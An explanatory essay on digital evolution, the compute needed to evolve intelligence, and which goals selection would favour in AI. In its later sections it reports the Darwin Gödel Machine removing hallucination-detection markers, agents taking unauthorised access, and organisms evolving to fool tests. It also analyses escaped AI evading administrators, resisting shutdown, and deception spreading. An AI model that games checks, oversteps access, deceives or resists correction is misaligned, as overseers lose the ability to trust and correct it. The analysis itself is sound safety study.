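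The researchers expected critics to say that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing an ability with useful simpler versions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such versions, and that the ability never evolved without them. This is a sound defence of Darwin's account of complex organs, but it gives less support to the idea that intelligence will evolve in unattended software, because people chose both the final ability and the simpler ones that Avida rewarded. In 20 of the 23 successful populations, the mutation that first produced EQU would have harmed the organism if EQU had earned no reward. Once an organism solved all nine rewarded problems, as the best line did from its 306th change, there was no further reward for solving new ones.

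### What open-ended evolution requires

Evolution is open-ended if it keeps producing new and more complex forms instead of settling into a stable state. A population that cycles endlessly between the same hosts and parasites is not open-ended, because it produces nothing new. One that keeps producing new variants of equal complexity is a borderline case. Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, requires only that new and surprising organisms keep appearing and that some be more complex. He judged that no artificial system had achieved this. Most soon reached a nearly stable state, and none had stayed interesting enough to make its creator unwilling to switch it off.

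Variation, heredity and selection are therefore not enough. Taylor proposes five requirements, which he thinks are jointly sufficient:

1. Individuals must be robust enough to survive until they reproduce.
2. Their world must allow a practically unlimited variety of organisms and of interactions between them.
3. Parents must be able to produce offspring more complex than themselves.
4. Mutations must often lead from one workable organism to another that is at least about as fit.
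5. Something must keep driving change, usually other organisms that are evolving too.

Tierra meets some of these requirements better than others. Its programs are robust because no program can overwrite another, but the same protection limits how they can interact. Like von Neumann's machines, they can have offspring more complex than themselves, and the small instruction set makes workable mutations more common. Arms races between hosts and parasites drive change for a while. Tierra meets the second requirement least well, because its world consists of little more than memory and processor time. Animals evolved eyes, wings and other new ways of sensing and acting on their surroundings. Tierran programs can evolve new ways of combining their instructions, but their world has nothing like light or air for them to use.

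Judging whether a system is open-ended also requires a way to measure it. The philosopher Mark Bedau and the physicist Norman Packard proposed evolutionary activity, which gives each variant a counter that rises by one in every generation in which the variant is present. If *aᵢ* is the counter of variant *i*, and *D* is the number of variants alive, the average activity is:

Ā = (1/D) Σ aᵢ

Useful variants tend to last, so their counters climb, but some useless ones also last by luck. To allow for this, researchers run a "shadow" population with the same rates of birth, death and mutation, but choose at random which organisms reproduce. If no counter in the shadow population ever passes 50, a variant whose counter passes 50 in the real population probably got there through selection. If 30 new variants pass 50 in the first thousand generations, four in the second thousand and none after that,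 adaptation has stopped. If new variants keep passing 50 and total activity keeps growing, the evolution counts as unbounded.

In 1997 Bedau, Packard and colleagues compared the fossil record with Evita, a simplified relative of Tierra, and concluded that such systems lack the open-ended pattern found in nature. This is weaker evidence about Tierra than it seems, because parasites drove much of Tierra's evolution, while Evita had no parasites and limited interaction between organisms.

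No measure is generally accepted, partly because the result depends on whether researchers count genes, whole programs or species as variants. Activity also measures how long useful variants last, which is a poor guide to their complexity. An endless succession of slightly different 80-instruction parasites, each briefly successful, would keep producing new activity. Alastair Channon reported that Geb, his world of agents with evolving neural networks, passed a test based on activity. Taylor cites Channon's work but still describes open-endedness as a goal that hasn't been reached. Measures of complexity require a definition of complexity that neither random noise nor a mass of identical copies can satisfy, and researchers disagree about that definition too.

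### Replicators from random code

Ray and the Avida researchers wrote their first replicators by hand. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues tested whether one would arise on its own. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes each. Only ten of the 256 byte values were instructions, used to move through the string, change or copy a byte, or form a loop. The computer repeatedly picked two strings, joined them, ran the result as a program and separated them again. The joined string was both program and data, so it could rewrite itself as it ran.

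The researchers did not score the strings, but self-replicating programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. This happened about as often when they turned random mutation off, and they concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another.

*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), from the same Google team, revised this conclusion. The earlier experiment could detect a replicator only after it had spread. Using a test that detects a replicator as soon as it appears, the team found that the interacting soup went through about 5 million programs before producing one. Uniformly random strings needed 29 million, but random strings in which half the bytes were instructions needed only 450,000. Random generation can therefore produce a first replicator quickly if enough of the bytes are instructions. Interaction matters afterwards,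 because a replicator can spread only by overwriting other programs.

In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, no replicators arose from random code in billions of executions, and none arose in a modified version. Both versions can express any computation, and replicators placed in the soup by hand often took it over. But the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write took 60 bytes in SUBLEQ and 25 in the modified version.

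The most interesting later evolution occurred in a simulation of the Z80, a 1970s processor, with 16-byte programs on a grid. The first replicators copied themselves in a roundabout way, and several variants coexisted. Replicators that used the processor's instructions for copying blocks of memory then replaced them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues see such results as a possible beginning and ask how much complexity could eventually arise. So far, as in Tierra, the improvements have mostly been in copying. The experiments suggest that evolution can start easily, at least in a favorable programming language, but they do not show that it keeps going.

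### Language models as the source of mutations

A language model can replace random mutation by proposing sensible changes. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used one this way to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. Biologists use her as an image of species that must keep adapting because their rivals do.

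In each round, the system evolves one new champion to fight all the earlier champions together. The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, alters existing programs, and the system tests the results in battle. To preserve variety, it sorts programs by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and each program competes for a place only with others of its type. The scoring rewards both staying alive and eliminating others. A battle between *N* programs has *N* points, which the system gives out at a steady rate, split equally among the programs still running. If four programs all survive to the halfway mark and three then crash at once, each loser gets half a point and the survivor gets two and a half.

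Programs the model wrote without evolution beat an average of 1.7% of the 294 human-written programs in a test set. The researchers then evolved a specialist against each of the 294. Together, the specialists defeated or tied with 96% of the human programs, but the average specialist did so against only 28%. Evolving programs against a growing list of past champions produced better generalists, and one of the best defeated 80% of human-written programs.

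Kumar and colleagues found that champions from 96 separate runs, with different starting programs, came to behave more alike as they got better at Core War, although their code remained different. Their behaviour also changed more slowly from round to round. This slowdown is partly built in, since each new champion makes up a smaller share of a growing list of opponents. The convergence between runs was more surprising, because competition of this kind might be expected to drive programs in ever more directions. The researchers compare it with the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals, but it also suggests that Core War, which stayed the same throughout, has a limited number of good strategies.

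A more basic difference from Tierra is that this experiment uses artificial selection, as breeders do. A Core War program may copy itself during a battle, but those copies do not produce the next generation. The researchers' software chooses which programs the language model will alter next. Ray had argued that such selection "can never be as creative as natural selection", because organisms that select one another find uses and weaknesses that no experimenter would think of.

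### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Boudry and his critics disagree about, applies the same method to AI agents. It is partly named after a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a program may rewrite itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with tests.

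The system begins with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small amount of code that lets it run commands and edit files. The model never changes. An agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes one improvement to its code and makes the change, which creates a new agent. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins an archive of possible parents and goes through more tests.

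High-scoring agents are more likely to become parents, especially if they have had few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance. A lineage can therefore continue after a setback like the one that led to EQU in Avida. In the line that led to the best agent on one benchmark, agents scored lower than their parents at the 4th and 56th iterations.

After 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had added more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and pick the best. Progress was slower when the researchers stopped agents from changing the code that makes the improvements, or when they kept only the latest agent instead of an archive. The gains extended beyond a single model or test.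 With a newer language model, the best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 59.5% of tasks, against 19% for the original agent.

The agents also learned to cheat. Zhang and colleagues used the system to try to reduce language models' tendency to make things up, such as claiming to have run tests that they had not run. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company involved in the work, reported that the system sometimes removed the markers the researchers used to detect these false claims, despite explicit instructions not to. The score then showed success although the problem remained. Selection favored whatever the detector missed, as it would have favored worms that Leitl's system administrators failed to find. In this case, people could read the code and see what had happened.

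People also defined the system's fitness criterion, as Boudry pointed out, and the agents could not change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. Later systems relax some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which considers how an agent's descendants perform, not just the agent's own score. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), newer systems such as Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, which makes them "fully open-ended".

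Some AI researchers use the term "open-ended" more loosely than Taylor does. They apply it to any system whose products an observer finds both new and learnable, which excludes random noise but does not require selection without human criteria. An agent that can rewrite its own method of improvement has more room to explore than one that cannot. But as long as it is selected for scoring well on tasks that people have set, it resembles Avida more than Tierra, though with a much better source of mutations.

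### Principle, environment or scale

Open-ended evolution might be impossible in principle in any digital world, which would explain the plateau. The best argument for this is that a programmer fixes in advance how code affects the world, so evolution can only rearrange what the programmer put in. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* points out that the replicators in the random soup evolve while the interpreter, the program that runs them, stays the same.

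The case that digital evolution is limited in principle is weak. The laws of physics are as fixed as the rules of a digital world, and brains evolved under them. Ray noted that instruction sets like Tierra's can express any computation, so complex programs are possible, although this does not show that selection would find them. Tierra also did not run out of possibilities, since its memory of 300,000 bits has about 10⁹⁰³⁰⁹ possible states and its longest runs lasted for fewer than three billion instructions.

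The best evidence that the environment is responsible comes from Avida. The 50 populations rewarded only for EQU had the same number of organisms and the same mutation rates as the others, and they tested more variants, but none evolved EQU because their world lacked intermediate rewards. Other organisms can also enrich an environment. Ray put hosts of 20 lengths into Tierra with mutation turned off, and after 30 million instructions only eight lengths were left. When he added one kind of parasite, 16 kinds of program, including the parasite, remained after 35 million instructions.

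The argument for scale is that these experiments were tiny and short compared with life on Earth. In Ray's slowest run, programs stayed at about 80 instructions for 1.44 billion executed instructions before much longer ones suddenly took over. Anyone who stopped that run after a billion would have wrongly concluded that the plateau was permanent. More computing would also allow richer environments, so the effects of scale and environment are hard to separate. But the failure of the EQU-only populations suggests that more computing helps little when the environment doesn't reward intermediate steps.

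The environment is therefore the best-supported explanation, with scale as a likely contributor. No undirected population of programs has come anywhere near intelligence, which is strong evidence against the fear that simple worms or digital organisms would become intelligent if left alone. This record is much less reassuring about AI agents evolving on the internet. Their environment would include people, money, security software and one another, which is closer to Taylor's requirements than Tierra's environment was. They would also start from language models that can already write code, so they would not have to evolve intelligence from an 80-instruction replicator.

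## How much computing it would take to evolve intelligence

Digital organisms have come nowhere near intelligence, but evolution on Earth began with microbes and eventually produced people, with nobody directing it. If variation and selection were enough, a large enough computer could in principle repeat the process. Moravec was making this evolutionary argument for machine intelligence by 1976. He compared it with flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things could fly long before anyone built an aircraft.

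*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two versions of the argument from evolution to AI. The first is that evolution's success suggests intelligence is not extremely hard to design, so engineers should be able to do it by some method. The second is that engineers could rerun evolution on very fast computers. Only the second is relevant to digital organisms, since nobody designs their abilities. Rerunning evolution would work only if computers became fast enough and if evolution's success on Earth was not a fluke.

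### Counting the neurons

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing required by counting neurons, because running each candidate brain to see how well it performs would probably take more computing than any other part of evolving a mind. They ignored evolution before the first nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago, because a computer that runs on electricity does not need to evolve a metabolism.

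Insects dominate the neuron count. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly (100,000), they have 10²⁴ in total. Shulman and Bostrom raised this to 10²⁵ to cover all other animals. The human population before farming had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons.

Models that lump neurons together may need only one operation per neuron per second. A very simple model of a single neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, a realistic electrical model takes 1.2 million, and the most detailed models take up to 10,000 times as many as the electrical model. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than real time. With the most detailed models, simulating 10²⁵ neurons at 10¹⁰ operations per second each, sped up by a factor of 10⁹, would take 10⁴⁴ operations per second for a year.

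Shulman and Bostrom estimate that evolving intelligence would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The low end seems to be a thousand times too small, since their own inputs give about 10³⁴, but their conclusion holds either way. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶ operations per second. Computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, and another century at that pace would have reached only about 10³¹.

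Shulman and Bostrom thought that engineers could evolve intelligence with much less computing than it would take to replicate natural selection. Natural selection does not specifically favor intelligence. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and in a deadly environment an animal may die before its learning becomes useful. Much of selection concerns other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. An engineer could reward problem-solving directly and set steadily harder tests. Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much computing this would save, but thought reductions of 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude were possible.

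Most of these reductions in computing require a breeder. Programs spreading over a network without permission would face much the same inefficiencies as animals, because selection would favor whatever got copied. The administrators in Leitl's scenario would also make the network deadly to them. Intelligence should therefore take much more computing to evolve in the wild than in a laboratory.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

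In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in a draft report on when AI might transform the world. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she treated computing power as the key bottleneck. She used six "anchors", biological guides to how much computing it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020. The evolution anchor gave the highest estimate, about 10⁴¹ operations in total. According to Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, this anchor estimates how much computation all animals have performed over the course of evolution.

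Cotra's total is about 10²⁵ operations per second, for all the animals alive at once, multiplied by the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons appeared. Given Shulman and Bostrom's count of neurons, that rate is only one operation per neuron per second, which matches the simplest models of a neuron. The most detailed models would bring the total to about 3 × 10⁵¹.

The anchor also leaves out the computing needed to simulate the animals' environment. The forum post *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's* raises this objection, and a reply suggests that evolving AI might play fairly simple games for an enormously long time. If 10¹⁹ insects share 10²⁵ operations per second, each insect's brain gets a million of them. A game world that needed another million per insect would only double the total, while a world that modelled the air around every wing could need many thousands of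 times as much computing as the brains.

Shulman and Bostrom doubted that evolution would need such realism, and thought an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better. Robots could evolve in the real world instead, but only in real time, so repeating important steps of evolution might take millions of years. Simulated worlds that need less computing carry a risk too, because evolution can stall without intermediate rewards, as it did in Avida.

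Ahuja and Schmidt, who collected criticisms of the anchor in 2023, used thermodynamics to derive an upper limit of 2 × 10⁴⁰ operations, a fifth of Cotra's figure. They also gave reasons to distrust the whole approach, including their own result. The anchor is useful as a rough guide to scale, but an error of a factor of a thousand in either direction would not be surprising.

### How far the world's chips fall short

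Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. If chips achieve half of that in practice, the calculation is:

20,000,000 × 10¹⁵ = 2 × 10²² operations per second

2 × 10²² × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁹ operations per year

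10⁴¹ / (6.3 × 10²⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹¹ years

All these chips together would need 160 billion years, more than ten times the age of the universe. Finishing within one year would require 160 billion times as much computing capacity, or about 37 doublings. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of newly sold chips doubles every nine months, and its *Data Insights* reports that the total stock is growing at nearly the same pace, by a factor of 2.6 in a year. At nine months each, 37 doublings would take 28 years, so the stock would be large enough around the end of 2053.

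Directed mutation, in which a language model proposes the changes, could reduce the computing needed. If it cut the number of operations by a factor of a million, it would remove 20 of the 37 doublings. The million is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the reduction for anything as complex as intelligence.

| Assumption | Operations needed | Years with the 2025 stock | Doublings to reach one year | Time at nine months per doubling |
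| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directed mutation saves a factor of a million | 10³⁵ | 160,000 | 17 | 13 years |
| Cotra's anchor | 10⁴¹ | 160 billion | 37 | 28 years |
| Simulated environment costs 1,000 times as much as the brains | 10⁴⁴ | 160 trillion | 47 | 35 years |
| Most detailed neurons | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 5 × 10²¹ | 72 | 54 years |

The dates are much less certain than the number of doublings. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year over a longer period starting in 2022. At that rate, the doublings would take 22 years instead of 28. At the pace Shulman and Bostrom assumed in 2012, they would take 75.

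Growth at today's rate is also unlikely to last that long. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching a trillion dollars a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and the largest cloud companies are raising theirs by about 70% a year. At that rate, total spending would exceed today's world output within nine years. Energy is a tighter limit. Twenty million H100s, with their cooling and other equipment, draw about 28 gigawatts. At the same efficiency, a stock of chips 160 billion times larger would need more than 20,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even with the millionfold saving, it would use over 200 times as much energy as humanity does now. Chips will become more efficient, but they would have to improve enormously.

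The calculation also makes evolution look easier by assuming that every AI chip in the world is assigned to the task. Programs evolving without permission might get a thousandth of that computing power, which would then have to double ten more times. For evolution from scratch, these numbers support Leitl, who doubted Molloy's claim that it would be quick.

### Whether evolution was lucky

Even 10⁴¹ operations might not be enough, because the estimate assumes that a planet like Earth can be expected to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom ask readers to imagine that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ life-bearing planets. Any people who evolved would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved on nearly every such planet. Because of this observation selection effect, the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is poor evidence that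 it evolves often.

If luck of this kind was necessary, the computing required rises in proportion to how unlikely it was. If the odds were one in a thousand per planet, a programmer would have to simulate a thousand Earths on average, which would take 10⁴⁴ operations in total. No computer would ever be large enough if the odds were one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

Philosophers disagree about how much people can infer from their own existence. Suppose a fair coin decides whether ten people (heads) or a thousand (tails) are created, each in their own room, numbered from 1, and a woman finds herself in room 7. Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random member of whichever group exists. Her chance of being in room 7 is 1 in 10 if the coin landed heads and 1 in 1,000 if it landed tails, so she should think heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption,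 she should also count her existence as evidence for tails, which creates 100 times as many people, so the two effects cancel and the odds are even.

Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption makes it almost certain that intelligence is not astronomically hard to evolve, because there would be vastly more observers like us if it were easier. But it supports this conclusion so strongly that hardly any biological evidence could overturn it. It also implies that anyone who assigns even a tiny probability to the existence of infinitely many observers like us must become certain that they exist. People who find these implications unacceptable can use the self-sampling assumption alone, but they then need evidence that evolved observers wouldn't be guaranteed to see regardless of how hard intelligence is to evolve.

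Shulman and Bostrom find evidence in convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, that getting from simple nervous systems to fairly complex minds does not take extraordinary luck. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also became clever after their ancestors split from ours. These animals count as evidence because humans could have existed on a planet without them, whereas humans were bound to find intelligence in their own lineage, however unlikely it was to evolve.

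This evidence leaves both the early and late steps in the evolution of intelligence uncertain. Neurons evolved before the lineages separated, so every lineage could have inherited some rare and lucky feature. Eyes, for example, evolved many times, but always with light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. No species besides humans has reached human-level intelligence, which could mean that the last steps are hard, or only that the first species to get there prevents others from following. An octopus brain may also work in a way that evolution could not extend to human-level thought, just as a chess program's methods are of little use for other tasks.

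The timing of evolution also gives a clue to how many improbable steps intelligence required. If there were *n* such steps, each of which would usually take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life, then on the rare planets where all of them happen in time, the chance that they finish within a fraction *f* of that period is *fⁿ*. Life on Earth had used about 80% of the available time when humans appeared. With seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of successful planets would finish that early, and with 100 steps the chance would be about one in five billion. So there were probably few hard steps, and probably at most one since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. This limits only the number of hard steps, and a single one could still be so unlikely that it almost never happens.

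Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence moderately supports the view that intelligence is not exceedingly hard to evolve. This conclusion is reasonable for the evolution of crow-level intelligence from simple brains, but much less secure for the earlier evolution of simple brains and the later evolution of human-level intelligence.

### Starting from trained models

Engineers have since made highly capable AI without rerunning evolution. According to Our World in Data, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute of any AI model, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Cotra's evolution anchor is about 100 trillion times larger. The world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 could perform GPT-6 Astra's training operations in 13 hours. This progress supports the version of the evolutionary argument that relied on engineers finding another method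 much more than the version that relied on repeating evolution.

The observation selection effect does not weaken the evidence from language models, because people would be here to see the result whether or not engineers had succeeded in building them. But this evidence does not show that blind evolution easily produces intelligence, because language models learned from an enormous amount of writing by humans, whose minds had already evolved.

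That difference hardly matters for this danger, because evolving software could now start from a trained model, which is far more advanced than Leitl's primeval slime. It would not need 10⁴¹ operations or a lucky planet. The AI would also be there from the beginning, which greatly weakens the doubt behind Finney's first assumption, that evolution in the wild would never get as far as AI.

The number of variants that can be tried still depends on how much computing each one needs. If each one needed its own training run on the scale of GPT-6 Astra, all the chips in the world at the end of 2025 could produce only about 670 a year. Changing a model's prompt or adapter takes far less computing. Suppose a model uses 10¹² operations per token and each variant handles a million tokens before selection acts on it. A thousandth of the world's chips could then try about 600 million variants a year,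 some 50 times as many as the average Avida population tested when it was rewarded for simpler abilities as well as EQU. That is ample for adapting an existing system to new surroundings, but it is tiny beside the 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time, so any large advance would have to come from well-chosen changes rather than sheer numbers.

A capable ancestor also doesn't guarantee capable descendants. Large models take more storage and computing power, so selection may favour smaller, cruder ones, as it often favoured short programs in Tierra. Evolution from trained models would keep or increase their intelligence only where intelligence gained them more copies than they lost by needing those extra resources. Even then, progress might level off, as it has in earlier digital evolution.

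## What goals selection would produce

Evolving software might slowly become intelligent, or it might be intelligent from the start because it descends from trained models. In either case, selection determines only which variants become common. The goals of those variants, if they have any, depend on which goals led to copies in the environment where they evolved. Being a product of natural selection therefore does not by itself make an AI indifferent to humans, though worries about evolved AI often assume it does.

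### Selection for copying without a wish to copy

Humans show how much an organism's goals can differ from what natural selection favours. Every human ancestor back to the first cell left descendants, yet hardly anyone tries to leave as many as possible. People want sex, food, company, status and a good life for the children they have. For most of history, those wants led people to have enough children to spread the genes behind them. Contraception then let people have sex without having children, and hundreds of millions use it, including biologists who know what selection favours.

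If programs with more processor time make more copies of themselves, selection may produce an agent whose goal is to get processor time, and the agent may keep that goal even on a machine where it cannot copy itself. Similarly, developers who select AI for helpful behaviour may get an AI whose goal is to help, or one whose goal is something that went along with helping during selection, such as getting a user's approval.

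Contraception is recent, though, and humans are still evolving. Suppose one person in a million had an inherited wish for many children, and people with that wish left 20% more descendants than everyone else each generation. They would make up half the population after 76 generations, which is about two thousand years for humans but eleven weeks for programs that copy themselves once a day. Evolved programs might therefore come to want copies more directly than people do. But such a wish spreads only if it produces more copies than simpler mechanisms would, and the 20-instruction program took over the 1,200-cell memory without wanting anything.

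### Where people have no influence on copying

Suppose that, in the ecosystem scenario, an escaped AI exists in two equally common forms. One avoids computers that hospitals need. The other takes every machine it can and so makes 5% more copies per generation. After 50 generations, the first form has fallen from half the population to 8%. The second form's advantage comes from the extra machines it takes, not from harming patients.

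An AI's concern for people could disappear even if it did not hinder copying. Fish that live in dark caves have often lost their sight, partly because a mutation that damages an eye does little harm in the dark. Similarly, if concern for people had no effect on an AI's number of copies, selection would not remove copying errors that damaged that concern. The loss could be slow. If one copy in a thousand lost the trait each generation and none regained it, half the population would still have it after almost 700 generations. An AI descended from a carefully trained model might therefore keep its concern for people long after escaping, particularly if it copied itself accurately.

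An AI whose goals are indifferent to humans may still pay close attention to them. System administrators who hunt escaped programs affect which ones survive, so selection would favour programs that anticipate and evade the administrators, as Leitl expected. A program could understand people well enough to do this without caring about them.

Bostrom made a broader version of this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution*. Much of what people value, such as music, humour, play and idle conversation, takes time that they could use to compete. These activities may have evolved partly as advertisements of a healthy and capable brain, because only such a brain can manage them. Digital minds could prove their abilities more efficiently, for instance by letting others inspect them, and would then gain nothing from the advertisements. Bostrom imagined minds handing over more and more mental tasks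 to specialised modules that do them better, until the economy is still productive but nobody in it is conscious. He concluded that only global coordination could prevent such an outcome, since any group that refused to compete would lose ground to groups that competed.

How fast valued traits would disappear depends on how fierce the competition is. People in rich countries have kept up their music and conversation because they can waste an afternoon without losing their livelihood. Selection among programs could be much stricter, since a program can fill any spare capacity with copies of itself within minutes. Bostrom's argument, like the example of the hospital computers, is about what unregulated competition favours. It includes no estimate of how long valued traits would last.

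### Resources and survival as instrumental goals

An indifferent AI endangers people only if it also takes something they need. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the usual reason to expect this in 2008, when he argued that a sufficiently capable AI with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and keep itself running. His argument applies whether or not the AI evolved. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers, and none if it were switched off. It would also have reason to stop people from changing its goal, because it would prove fewer theorems with a different one. Acquiring computers and surviving are called instrumental goals because the AI values them only as means to prove theorems.

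This argument applies even to a single AI that never copies itself, provided it has a lasting goal and can plan. The evolutionary argument requires a population of replicators, which may have neither goals nor foresight. The two arguments also imply different behaviour. A planner that wants to prove one theorem has no reason to keep running afterwards, whereas an evolved urge to keep running could persist when it serves no purpose, as a taste for sugar does in people with plenty to eat. Selection does not always favour survival, though. Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, and a computer worm that deletes itself after sending out copies may spread better than one that stays and attracts attention.

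Boudry sees an AI's goal as only a narrow target for the task at hand. If so, any interest in resources would end with the task, which is a reason to doubt the instrumental argument. But an agent that works on one instruction for weeks has plenty of time to find that more computers or wider access would help. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had already sought access that nobody had given them.

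Selection could also undermine the basis of Boudry's reassurance. Customers who pay for agents that stick to a job without reminders are selecting for persistent goals. The market would then produce the kind of goals that the instrumental argument depends on, even though no customer wanted an AI that resists being switched off.

### Where people decide what to copy

If people control copying, variants that please them leave more copies, which is how breeders got friendly dogs. But breeders see only behaviour. Suppose a company tests three AIs. One cares about its customers, another cares only about its ratings, and the third wants something unrelated but has worked out that the company copies helpful AIs. All three answer every test question politely and correctly, so the company copies them equally. Their behaviour would differ only where nobody checks, or where customers rate a comforting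 falsehood above the truth. Wider testing reduces the room for such differences, but the company still cannot use it to tell which of the three it has.

Deception spreads if deceptive AIs leave more copies than honest ones, and the Price equation from Hendrycks's argument gives the rate. Let *z* be 1 for a deceptive AI and 0 for an honest one, so the average z̄ is the deceptive share of the population. If copying is exact, only the selection term remains, and the share changes in one generation by Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄, where *w* is the number of copies an AI leaves and w̄ is its average. The covariance is the average of the product *wz* minus the product of the averages, w̄z̄.

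Suppose half the population is deceptive with a fitness of 1.2, half is honest with a fitness of 1.0, and copying is exact. The average fitness is 1.1, and the calculation is:

Cov(w, z) = 0.5 × 1.2 − 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

Δz̄ = 0.05 / 1.1 ≈ 0.045

The deceptive share rises from 50% to 54.5% in one generation and reaches 97% after twenty. Retraining can outweigh this advantage, as it did with the agents that were lax about the law. Deception dies out if developers catch and retrain more than one in six of the deceptive copies in each generation, because 1.2 × 5/6 = 1, but they can catch only the copies that their tests detect.

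A well-known accident with digital organisms shows how a test can fail. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve software, describes an experiment by Charles Ofria, a co-creator of Avida. Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with high mutation rates without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster. He had the system pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and delete the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

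Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. They had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying, so they seemed harmless in the test and multiplied quickly outside it. After he changed the inputs to match the random ones organisms normally received, they evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying, but only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and afterwards half of its kind still got the benefit. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds in the main population and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

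These organisms were short programs with no concept of a test or of Ofria. Deceptive behaviour can therefore evolve without intelligence or any intention to deceive, as long as a test differs detectably from normal life and rewards a behaviour that brings no advantage elsewhere. This partly answers Boudry and Friederich, who wondered how selfishness could build up gradually without designers noticing. Ofria was looking for exactly the trait that evolved, and his test did not detect it. He eventually noticed because he could see every organism in the population, which a developer cannot do when the AI runs on other people's machines.

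Evolution also produces programs that exploit tests, and this doesn't require distinguishing tests from normal life. In the same collection, a system called GenProg evolved repairs for a faulty sorting program, which passed if its output was in order. One repair made the program return an empty list, which passed because it had no items to be out of order. In another experiment, programs earned points for matching correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, which gave it and all its competitors perfect scores.

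### AI that designs its own successors

Mutations in DNA are small and random, so biologists can often treat their effect as a minor correction to selection. But an AI that designs its own successor could alter any trait completely in one generation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) replaces random mutation with a branching tree. Each point is a program, and its branches are the successors it might design, each with a certain probability. The process never returns to an earlier point. People set a program's fitness by deciding how much computing power its successors receive, but they do not control what it designs.

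In this model, a program's own fitness is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of only 1.5, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's lineage is twice as large as B's. After two they are equal, and after ten B's is 256 times larger. Harris measures this long-run success with the lineage exponent:

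g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

Here *Z(s)* is the size of a program's lineage after *s* generations, starting from one copy, so *g* is the lineage's long-run growth factor per generation, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. A lineage's share of the population falls toward zero if its growth factor stays below that of the population as a whole.

This process doesn't guarantee improvement, because fitness falls forever if every program designs a slightly worse one. Harris therefore adds a "locking" condition, which requires every program to have at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only makes more copies like itself. If η is 1%, for example, then on average at least one in a hundred of a good design's successors is a locked copy, even if the rest are failures. Harris proves that under this condition, if fitness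 has an upper limit, the population's average fitness approaches the highest fitness of any reachable design. This happens because locked lines of good designs keep growing at their full rate, while worse designs shrink to a negligible share of the population.

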